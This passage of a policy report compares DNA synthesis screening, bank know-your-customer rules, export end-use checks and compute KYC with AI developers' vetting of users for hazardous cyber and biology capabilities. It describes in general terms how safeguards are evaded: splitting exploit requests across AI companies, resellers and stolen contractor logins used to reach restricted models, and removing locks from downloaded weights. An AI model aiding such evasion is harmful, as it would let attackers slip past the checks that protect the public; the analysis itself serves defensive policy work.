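| EU Biotech Act | Proposal, adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet, later every seller or maker of synthetic DNA in the EU |

In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA providers to screen their customers. The new American policy has done little to change that, because it puts the duty on the buyer. A supplier that never sells to federal grantees can ignore it. Other laws impose some binding duties on providers, such as export controls on certain sequences, but they don't create a general duty to vet customers.

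The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would create one for the private sector. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill and cover every provider, reseller and machine maker that sells to American or foreign customers. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced bills. The EU proposal has the heaviest penalties, up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, and would require member states to audit providers. In Britain, ministers have named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP cites an estimate that it would spare Britain £3.50 in pandemic harm for every £1 spent. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a synthetic pandemic, and nobody has good data on that.

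### How much coverage is enough

IFP argues that screening is worthwhile even if refused customers can turn to companies that don't screen, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen risks a police investigation with every order. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Auto theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

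A simplified version of IFP's model shows what the argument needs. Let $c$ be the share of providers that screen, $e$ the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order, and $r$ the chance that the police stop a buyer whom a provider has caught. A buyer who picks providers at random, and keeps trying until an order arrives or the police intervene, succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1 - ce}{1 - ce(1 - r)}$$

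If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and the police stop half the buyers who are caught, the buyer succeeds 95% of the time when 10% of providers screen, 78% when 40% do, and 44% when 80% do. Each added provider helps more than the one before, which fits IFP's finding that patchy screening achieves almost nothing and that the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60% coverage. But if the police stop none of the buyers who are caught ($r = 0$), the buyer always succeeds eventually ($P = 1$) unless screening is perfect, because a buyer whose refusal goes unreported can try the next company.

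The formula also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which companies screen. Someone who knows of a company that doesn't screen will succeed at the first attempt. IFP therefore warns against publishing a list of companies that screen. The new federal policy requires such a list because grant recipients have to know where they may buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A supplier missing from the list may still screen, but a malicious buyer could start by trying the unlisted suppliers. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, nevertheless call the policy a big step toward Sentinel Bio's goals.

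### An order and a conversation

A DNA company can hold a single order for days, compare it with a list, call the biosafety officer, and ship only when satisfied. Conversations with an AI model are harder to review this way because the user expects each answer within seconds. A harmful plan may also emerge only from many messages that look innocent separately, and by the time a human reviewer has understood it, the model has already given most of its help.

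This difference determines when the vetting happens. A DNA company can wait until an order gives it a reason to investigate, then ask about that sequence. An AI developer has to vet users before they request anything, based on a general description of their work. Because the developer's approval covers thousands of requests rather than one order, each approval carries more risk, and the developer has less evidence to base it on.

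Developers can recover part of the advantage by selling results instead of access. A scan by Anthropic's Claude Security is similar to a DNA order, and Anthropic could hold a suspicious scan for review without interrupting a conversation. Selling results wouldn't suit penetration testers, who have to react to what they find at each step of an attack.

AI developers also have no agreed list of what is dangerous. Biologists know of about 1,400 microbes that cause human disease, and only a small fraction of those threaten public health or national security, so listing their sequences is at least a finite task. A voluntary consortium has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. NIST's new list matters because governments have been slower to do this and companies still use different databases. Nobody could compile an equivalent list for computer security, because the same request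 for an exploit can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories of its own, and other developers may classify them differently.

But the contrast is becoming less sharp. AI tools can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on a list. Screening companies have patched their software, and laboratory tests on harmless proteins suggested that such redesigns often don't work. Monrad and colleagues still accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. Splitting an order among several suppliers also closely resembles splitting an attack into harmless-looking prompts. OpenAI looks for patterns across related exchanges. DNA companies would have to pool their records to do the same, and work on a shared clearinghouse has only begun.

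Several parts of the DNA model would work well for AI developers. They can check everyone lightly and the few who need more access thoroughly, and they can ask an institution's own safety staff to confirm a project. OpenAI's program for biology models already makes institutions responsible for their users. Developers' vetting could also be tested by outsiders. The DNA industry relied on companies' own assurances for years before the government decided to test them, and AI developers' vetting still rests largely on such assurances. Keeping records for a long time would be harder to adopt. DNA suppliers will have to keep theirs for eight years, and some of Anthropic's customers already object to records being kept for 30 days.

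An AI developer can suspend an account within minutes, whereas a DNA company can't recall a package that has arrived. The developer loses this advantage when it releases a model's weights, much as a DNA company loses the chance to inspect an order when the customer uses a benchtop synthesizer. The new American policy requires synthesizers to have a built-in lock. A comparable lock in a downloaded model would be much easier to remove, since the user can change the model itself.

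In both industries, strict sellers lose customers to lax ones. Federal funding rules have eased this problem somewhat for DNA by making honest buyers ask for screening. IFP spoke with a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A government could likewise require its agencies and grantees to buy AI services only from developers that vet users of hazardous capabilities. That would reward careful developers, but it would not deter attackers the way uncertainty about DNA suppliers might, because anyone can find out which AI models are free to download, and downloading one doesn't risk a report to the police.

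## Know-your-customer rules in banking

Every bank in the United States must vet its customers, so in theory none can win business by skipping the checks. Many DNA makers are asking for a similar binding duty. The banks' duty grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made them keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress extended it during the war on drugs and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nearly every country now has similar rules, largely because of pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets the standards.

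### From a new account to a report

When a company applies for an account, the bank first confirms that the company exists and that the applicant is who they claim to be. It then has to find the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control the company. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes what can happen when nobody does this. In 2009, Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Investigators traced the company that had hired the plane to a cook at a Burger King in Auckland, who had signed papers as its director for a small fee, but they never found the real owners.

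Next, the bank asks what the account is for and uses the answer to judge the customer's risk. It runs extra checks on high-risk customers, such as foreign officials and foreign banks. The bank then compares the company's transactions with the activity it expected and updates its information when necessary. If something looks wrong, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer.

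The state sets these duties, but banks carry them out at their own expense, and supervisors punish those that don't comply. The supervision matters as much as the duties. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) points out that money-transfer businesses must also register and vet customers, but the tax agency supervises them weakly, and they seem to comply less than banks do.

The Treasury is rewriting the rules. In April 2026, it proposed letting banks shift effort toward higher-risk customers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), enforcement would focus on whether banks carry out their programs rather than on how they designed them. A second proposal followed on November 17. It would specify what banks must learn about each beneficial owner, but banks would no longer have to repeat the check whenever an existing customer opens another account, according to Newsroom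 America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The administration has also eliminated most of the ownership reporting that companies owed the government, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. Banks therefore have less official information to compare with a customer's answers.

### Whether firms ask for identification

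Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily someone can buy a shell company, which has no real business of its own, without revealing who they are. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 company-formation firms in 181 countries. The firms didn't know about the experiment. Every email asked for a confidential company. In the baseline version, the sender came from a rich country with little corruption. The researchers randomly assigned other versions, which changed the sender's background or added a sentence about money or the law.

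International rules require certified photo identification. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, found that 48% of the firms that replied to its emails did not ask for it, and 22% asked for no identification at all. The table gives the study's results outside the United States as shares of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | No ID required | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
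|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions legal penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money for secrecy | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Sender works in procurement in a corrupt country | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Sender's background suggests terrorist financing | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

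Even the apparent terrorist financier received 23 offers that required no identification, from 425 emails. American firms did worse on the baseline email, making 92 such offers in response to 829 emails and asking for certified identification only three times. Telling them that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules cut the share of emails that drew such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%. Citing international law made no significant difference, which suggests that firms respond more to a supervisor they know than to a rule.

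If a share $p$ of firms will sell without identification, a buyer needs about $1/p$ attempts on average. This came to 11 attempts worldwide, around 10 in rich countries and more than 25 in offshore centers, which had been under heavy international pressure to reform. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws, and found a worldwide figure of 10. The two groups of firms were not identical, so the small decline may mean nothing, but the numbers show no clear improvement.

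One popular reform in that decade was a public register of company owners. Britain did not verify what companies entered in its register, and one listed owner was a Mr. Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. AI developers have a similar weakness if they accept signed statements about an applicant's security without checking them.

An email exchange is only the start of a sale, and some firms might have asked for documents later. Many countries also don't regulate these firms, so banks might be expected to do better. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested this by asking banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies. Banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and offering them more money made little difference. The researchers think banks may just be following routines. A program with risk tiers could fail in the same way, because tiers are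 useful only if reviewers treat riskier applicants differently.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

The best-known estimate of the rules' effect is very low. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, puts their impact on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. The method is to divide what authorities recover by what criminals are thought to earn. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a blog post that wants the laws scrapped, quotes the figures:

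$$\frac{\$3 \text{ billion recovered per year}}{\$3 \text{ trillion in criminal funds per year}} = 0.1\%$$

Pol also estimates that businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what authorities recover. Other estimates of the share of criminal proceeds recovered are somewhat higher. The United Nations put it at 0.2% in 2011, and Europol found 1.1% in Europe in 2016.

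The $3 trillion figure is partly guesswork because criminals hide their finances, and Pol acknowledges that poor data keep the findings from being definitive. But even if the true amount were only a third as large, authorities would be recovering just 0.3% of it. Judge and Kashyap raise the more serious objection that seizures don't measure deterrence. A system that deterred every criminal from using banks would seize almost nothing, so it would look like a failure if judged by seizures.

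The estimate also leaves out how the reports help investigators. Judge and Kashyap cite a government survey of staff at six law enforcement agencies, in which 72% of respondents had used bank reports in existing investigations. The tax agency's criminal investigators found a related report on the main suspect in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. This doesn't show that the reports led to the suspects, because banks file so many that some suspects would have one anyway. Still, the rules probably help the police trace criminals much more than they stop criminals from using banks. Identity verification at an AI developer may likewise be more useful for tracing people who misuse a model than for keeping them out.

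### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It owed about $3.1 billion, including settlements that other agencies announced the same day, according to Fortune (2024). The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024, although its anti-money-laundering program looked adequate on paper. Executives had insisted on a flat budget while profits and risks grew.

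One money-laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep them cooperating. FinCEN found that the bank had filed more than 500 cash reports that did not name a customer who often carried the money into its branches in bags. The bank had stopped looking at what most customers did, and some of its own staff were working for criminals, so stricter identity checks when customers opened accounts would not have solved the problem.

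The case also provides mixed evidence on whether supervision works. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly pointed out problems with its monitoring, but the bank barely changed the system from 2014 to 2022. The eventual penalty was severe, and FinCEN required an independent monitor for four years and a search of old transactions for any the bank should have reported. The bank can do that search only because banks keep records, so an AI developer that deletes requests after 30 days could not do the same.

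### Why banks drop lawful customers

Penalties like this give banks a reason to avoid customers who are probably honest. In what is known as de-risking, a bank closes or refuses accounts for a whole class of customers instead of judging them individually. Money-transfer shops, charities that work in war zones and small foreign banks are common examples. If a customer brings in revenue $v$, checks cost $c$, and there is a chance $q$ of missing a crime that leads to a penalty $L$, the customer is worth keeping only when

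$$v > c + qL$$

A bank loses money on a shop that brings in $2,000 a year but costs $3,000 to check, even if the owner is honest. Refusing all such shops saves the bank money at the expense of the shops and their customers. FinCEN's plan to reduce work on low-risk customers would free some reviewers, but it wouldn't change this calculation for customers the bank considers risky.

De-risking may also do little for security. In the shell-company experiment, when the sender came from a corrupt country, fewer firms replied and fewer asked for identification, but the share willing to sell without identification stayed at about 9%. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful firms dropped out while careless ones were not deterred. A customer whom every careful bank refuses may likewise end up with a business that does fewer checks.

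The equivalent for independent security researchers would be an AI developer that refuses all individuals, or everyone from certain countries, because reviewing them properly costs more than their subscriptions earn. OpenAI's rule that only organizations may apply for its upper cybersecurity tier comes close to this, whatever OpenAI's reason for it. Researchers with good records would then have to join a company or use an open-weight model, whose use nobody monitors. The developer's accounts would not show the harm from these false rejections.

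### What AI programs lack

OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed identity checks, risk tiers and continued monitoring from banking, but not the legal system around them. No law requires an AI developer to vet the users of a hazardous capability, so a company can relax its checks if it finds them too expensive. No supervisor regularly inspects whether the checks work as described, and a program can look adequate on paper and still fail, as TD Bank's did.

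AI developers also have no shared body to which they must report suspicious users. FinCEN can combine what many banks have seen. In 2022, for instance, it reviewed 7,000 reports and identified 454 describing transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions. If an attacker asks one AI company for half of an exploit and another for the rest, each may see too little to be alarmed.

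AI developers could warn each other about suspicious customers, but they lack the legal protection that banks have. After 2001, Congress encouraged banks to share information and gave more protection from lawsuits to those that report customers. A developer that tells a competitor about a suspicious security firm could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement or damaging the firm's reputation. Banks must also keep their reports secret from the customer, whereas Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would send warnings to the customer itself.

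Copying the reporting system for AI would have drawbacks. Banks and other businesses filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996, and Judge and Kashyap cannot tell how many were merely defensive. In 2020, journalists obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports. A leak from an AI reporting body could be worse, because a penetration tester's requests may describe weaknesses that the client has not yet fixed. Delays would also matter more, since a bank's report can still help convict someone months after the money has moved, but a report about an exploit is most useful before anyone runs it.

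### Identity checks for computing power

Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the developer's checks but still needs chips to run it, and may rent them from a cloud provider. Some proposals would therefore extend KYC to sellers of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC in a plan to stop dangerous training runs, along with a global registry of computing resources and checks on where buyers keep their chips.

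US policy has moved toward narrower rules aimed mainly at China. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS, the export-control bureau, told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign when certain foreign-owned customers wanted help training an advanced model. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig. Under a rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026), buyers in China must run KYC checks on anyone who will use the chips remotely in order to import certain advanced chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22.

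The newest rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. To comply, a data center has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, much as a bank does. A shell company with no traceable owner could get past that check too.

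These measures would do little to stop a hacker with an open-weight model. They mostly concern large amounts of computing or a customer's nationality, while a single attack attempt can be very cheap. A cloud provider would have to vet even its smallest customers to notice such use, and would then have as much trouble as an AI developer telling an attack from an authorized test.

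## End-use checks in export control

Banks vet customers mostly on paper, but export officials can also visit a buyer after delivery and ask to see the goods. In the United States, BIS, the export-control bureau, does this for dual-use products such as machine tools, lasers and advanced chips.

### From an order to an inspection

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for AI servers from a company in Singapore that it has never dealt with. The manufacturer first compares the buyer's name and address with government lists. If the buyer is on the Entity List, the manufacturer needs a license, and its chance of getting one depends on the administration. The *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for listed companies, while BIS granted only 16 new ones from April to December 2025. The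 Unverified List names foreign parties that BIS tried to check but could not confirm as genuine.

The seller then looks for warning signs, such as a buyer who has no obvious use for the product, refuses installation and training, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. The seller may also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what, though the statement doesn't prove that any of this is true.

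If the sale needs a license, the seller applies to BIS, which processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Before deciding, BIS can order an end-use check called a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer is a legitimate business. After delivery, it can order another, called a post-shipment verification, to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

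The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, explains how a check works. A specialist picks a suspicious transaction from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An export control officer, usually posted at an embassy, visits the buyer, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

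- Favorable, if the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations.
- Unfavorable, if there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else.
- Unverified, if the officer cannot complete the check, for instance because the company refuses to cooperate or nobody can find it.

After either of the last two ratings, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines its future license applications more closely. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation. One weakness is that a company with advance notice of a visit can prepare for it.

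### Approval for trusted buyers

BIS can also approve a foreign company in advance as a Validated End User, which lets American suppliers send it specified products without applying for a license each time. This is the closest equivalent in export control to a trusted-access tier.

Companies can lose the status when policy changes. In September 2025, BIS revoked it for chip factories in China that Korean and Taiwanese companies own. BIS called the arrangement a loophole, which is an objection to the policy rather than a finding that the companies had misused anything. According to Introl, Samsung and SK hynix received annual licenses instead, so they now risk a refusal every year.

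The Biden administration had extended the idea to data centers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 revision that would have required approved data centers to meet baseline security obligations a year later. The revision was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS soon stopped enforcing and has now mostly rescinded.

### What fraction of shipments anyone inspects

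BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 took place before a license decision, roughly one for every 560 applications. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped, when BIS could no longer prevent the sale.

Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. There were 11 of these officers as of 2025, according to a House bill copied on congress.wiki, which works out to about 147 checks per officer a year, or nearly three a week. BIS has since begun hiring more enforcement staff.

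The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares post-shipment verifications with all US exports to China and Hong Kong. The last column of the table converts the audit's percentages.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Selected for verification | Share | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
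| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. The objection is fair, since goods such as soybeans don't need national security checks, and BIS must inspect a higher share of risky shipments than these figures suggest. But even if only one export in a hundred was worth checking, BIS would have selected about 1% of those in 2024.

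The latest detailed results come from the Russia audit. Of 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS counts both unfavorable and unverified checks as failures, and says that the failure rate of almost 20% demonstrates the checks' effectiveness. The rate suggests that specialists can pick suspicious buyers, but officers found signs of a violation in less than 6% of the checks. In most of the failures, they could not establish what had happened. BIS chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the rate can't be applied to exports in general.

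### What the auditors found

The auditors criticized how BIS handled its checks at least as much as the number of checks. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. Most specialists did not know about or use the main guide for choosing targets.

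BIS also failed to act on some of its results. Specialists never added 15 of the 94 unverified cases to the watch list, and took more than a year to add another 23. One company had not answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

The China audit similarly found that 99 of 642 verifications over five years were still open in the system. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

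The auditors asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to hurry. That risk is real because each officer already does nearly three checks a week, but without the assessment BIS cannot say whether 1,840 checks are enough. Congress will at least see more of the results, because an August 2025 law requires yearly reports on end-use checks and certain license applications involving listed companies (Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025)).

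GAO, the audit office of Congress, found a conflict of interest in checks on firearms exports. Trade-promotion staff do some of these checks, so the person who introduced an American company to a foreign distributor may later have to inspect that distributor.

### How AI chips reached China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case since January 2026, if the seller meets conditions that include testing by a third party in the United States. Smugglers avoid the license requirement by sending chips through companies in other countries.

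In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China. The indictment alleges that they used cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, firms that buy goods in their own name to pass them on. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the allegations are true, a check on the named buyer might have found a registered company with a plausible order, and the seller's staff had reason not to look further.

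A second case concerns Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A government inspector who met the same resistance would have had grounds for an "unverified" rating.

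Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were being diverted to China, but NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes Huang as now believing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. He told senators that the company could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press.

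Both statements could be true, since a seller can follow every rule and still supply a smuggler. But Nvidia earned money from these sales, so its earlier denials were weak evidence that its checks worked.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total volume of smuggling. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation by prosecutors in one case. A headline in The Information gives a figure of more than $7 billion for Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The two figures can't be added to estimate smuggling, because the second may include sales that were legal at the time and neither includes undiscovered shipments. With so few inspections, a low count of known cases would be weak evidence that the true number is low.

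### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. An officer who inspects that data center may still find every chip where the buyer promised it would be and rate the check favorable.

Since November 2023, the rules have also required a license when the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. But a Chinese customer that rents computing power receives no chips, so a locally owned data center in another country could buy the chips and rent out access to them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of such use in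 Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The rule that took effect on November 19 looks at who uses the computing power. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will provide "significant" computing to the Chinese and other companies the rule covers, and Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to

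$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

That is a small cluster compared with those of the companies that train leading models. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among its own linked data centers, because their chips count together. A customer that rents 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators may still stay below the threshold.

The rule also covers data centers that change their use after buying the chips. Those that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The government threatens to restrict future exports because it can do little about chips that have already left the country, which it cannot switch off.

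Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now requires a license too, except for companies headquartered in the United States. The requirement addresses both smuggling through intermediaries and remote use, but creates more paperwork for honest buyers in those countries.

Enforcement will be harder than counting chips, because an inspector has to check who owns the data center's customers. BIS must also enforce a rule it did not write, and it credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen that before.

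### China's draft controls

China has proposed export controls that treat remote use differently. Its draft of October 16, 2026, adds 23 AI technologies to a catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying a model that contains restricted technology abroad, but not access through an API. The strictest category would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

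The Chinese draft distinguishes between handing over a model and letting foreigners use it. American officials made a similar distinction for software until June, when the Commerce Department required a license for foreigners to use Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own servers. The Chinese approach makes sense if the aim is to keep the technology in China, because a foreign customer who only receives answers does not get the model. It would do little to stop a foreign hacker, who needs only the answers. The draft also exempts technology already released as open source, so it would not affect models whose weights anyone can download.

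### Watching a model and watching a chip

Chip sellers can't monitor how customers use their products or cut them off immediately, as a developer can with a model it hosts. BIS may visit a buyer once, months after delivery, and then take more than a year to record the result. Even a perfect inspection shows only where a chip is on one day and perhaps who is using it, not what it has computed.

Downloaded weights are harder to control than chips. Smugglers have to physically move chips, so an inspector can notice that they are missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The November rule also removed the unenforced export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of closed models.

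Chip sellers and AI developers are both vulnerable to an intermediary that looks honest. A newly formed company in Singapore won't be on any restricted-party list, and a security firm with a real office can pass an identity check and then run requests for a client who would fail one. The resellers that sold access to Claude did much the same, using accounts opened under false identities. More thorough checks on an intermediary help only if they also cover the people the intermediary is buying for.

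Two kinds of evidence can help with that. One is a mismatch between the purchase and the buyer's business, as when a small company with few known customers orders thousands of chips, or a firm of five testers sends requests about hundreds of unrelated networks. The other is how the customer responds to questions. Nvidia had this second kind of evidence once Megaspeed resisted scrutiny of its chips, but Megaspeed already had the chips. An AI developer that meets the same resistance can suspend access until the customer answers.

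## How far vetting reduces misuse

Export officials at least publish how many buyers they inspect and what they find. AI developers publish much less, so outsiders cannot calculate how much misuse their vetting prevents. The table compares AI developers' programs with the older systems as of early December 2026.

| Case | What is checked | What is watched afterwards | Known failures | Outcome data published |
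|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity, and for organizations also planned work and security | Requests, though less closely under zero data retention | A technical error probably let some individuals skip a proper check | 2,000 approvals, not split by tier |
| Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program | Identity, track record, attested security | Requests, which Anthropic normally keeps for 30 days | Outsiders used Mythos Preview for two weeks, apparently with a contractor's login | Numbers of Glasswing partners and of flaws they found |
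| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Affiliation, purpose, the institution's own controls | Use within the institution, which must report suspected misuse | None public | None apparent |
| Synthetic DNA makers | Every sequence, and the customer's purpose if a sequence is flagged | Very little once the DNA has shipped | Many providers filled an undercover tester's orders | One disputed test, other studies unpublished |
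| US banks | Identity, owners, purpose of the account | Transactions | TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume | Reports, seizures and penalties |
| US export control | Buyer, declared use, government lists | A small share of shipments | Verifications left open for years, alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion in servers | Numbers and some ratings of checks |
| NIH genetic data | Planned work, with an institution's signature | Yearly reports by the researcher | Unapproved uses and sharing | Approvals and known violations |

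Only the NIH figures give even a rough rate of known misuse, which was between 1% and 2% of approved investigators over about six years. Several of the worst failures, including TD Bank's and the Mythos Preview breach, had little to do with how strictly anyone judged applications.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them (0.5%) are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 15% of the rest. The program then admits ten malicious users and 16,915 honest ones, and turns away 2,985 honest applicants. If thieves take over 0.1% of the approved accounts in a year, they control about 17 accounts, more than the ten held by malicious applicants whom vetting missed.

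In general, with $M$ malicious and $H$ honest applicants, the number of accounts in the wrong hands after a year is

$$W = Ma + t\,[Ma + H(1-r)]$$

where $a$ is the share of malicious applicants who get in, $r$ the share of honest ones the program refuses, and $t$ the share of approved accounts that thieves take over. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Scenario | Malicious users admitted | Stolen accounts | Total | Honest applicants refused |
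|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 17 | 27 | 2,985 |
| Stricter admission (stops 95%, refuses 25% of honest applicants) | 5 | 15 | 20 | 4,975 |
| Better account security (thefts fall to 0.05%) | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2,985 |
| Looser admission (stops 50%, refuses 5% of honest applicants) | 50 | 19 | 69 | 995 |
| More malicious applicants (2% instead of 0.5%) | 40 | 17 | 57 | 2,940 |

Halving the thefts helps slightly more than halving the malicious admissions, and it avoids refusing 1,990 honest applicants. In the last two scenarios, malicious admissions are the bigger problem. Theft becomes the bigger problem when thieves take over more than $10/16{,}925$ of the accounts a year, or about one in 1,700. A large program that already vets well should therefore work on account security first, since nearly all its accounts belong to honest people and each one can be stolen. OpenAI's requirement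 that individual Daybreak users log in with a physical security key addresses this risk.

However, counting accounts may exaggerate the danger from theft. If the owner or the developer notices each theft after two weeks, the 17 stolen accounts give thieves a total of 238 days of use. Ten malicious users who go unnoticed all year have 3,650 days. The thieves would have to do about 15 times as much damage per day to cause the same total harm. They might, because a thief who expects to lose the account soon has reason to hurry, and an AI agent can attempt many attacks in two weeks.

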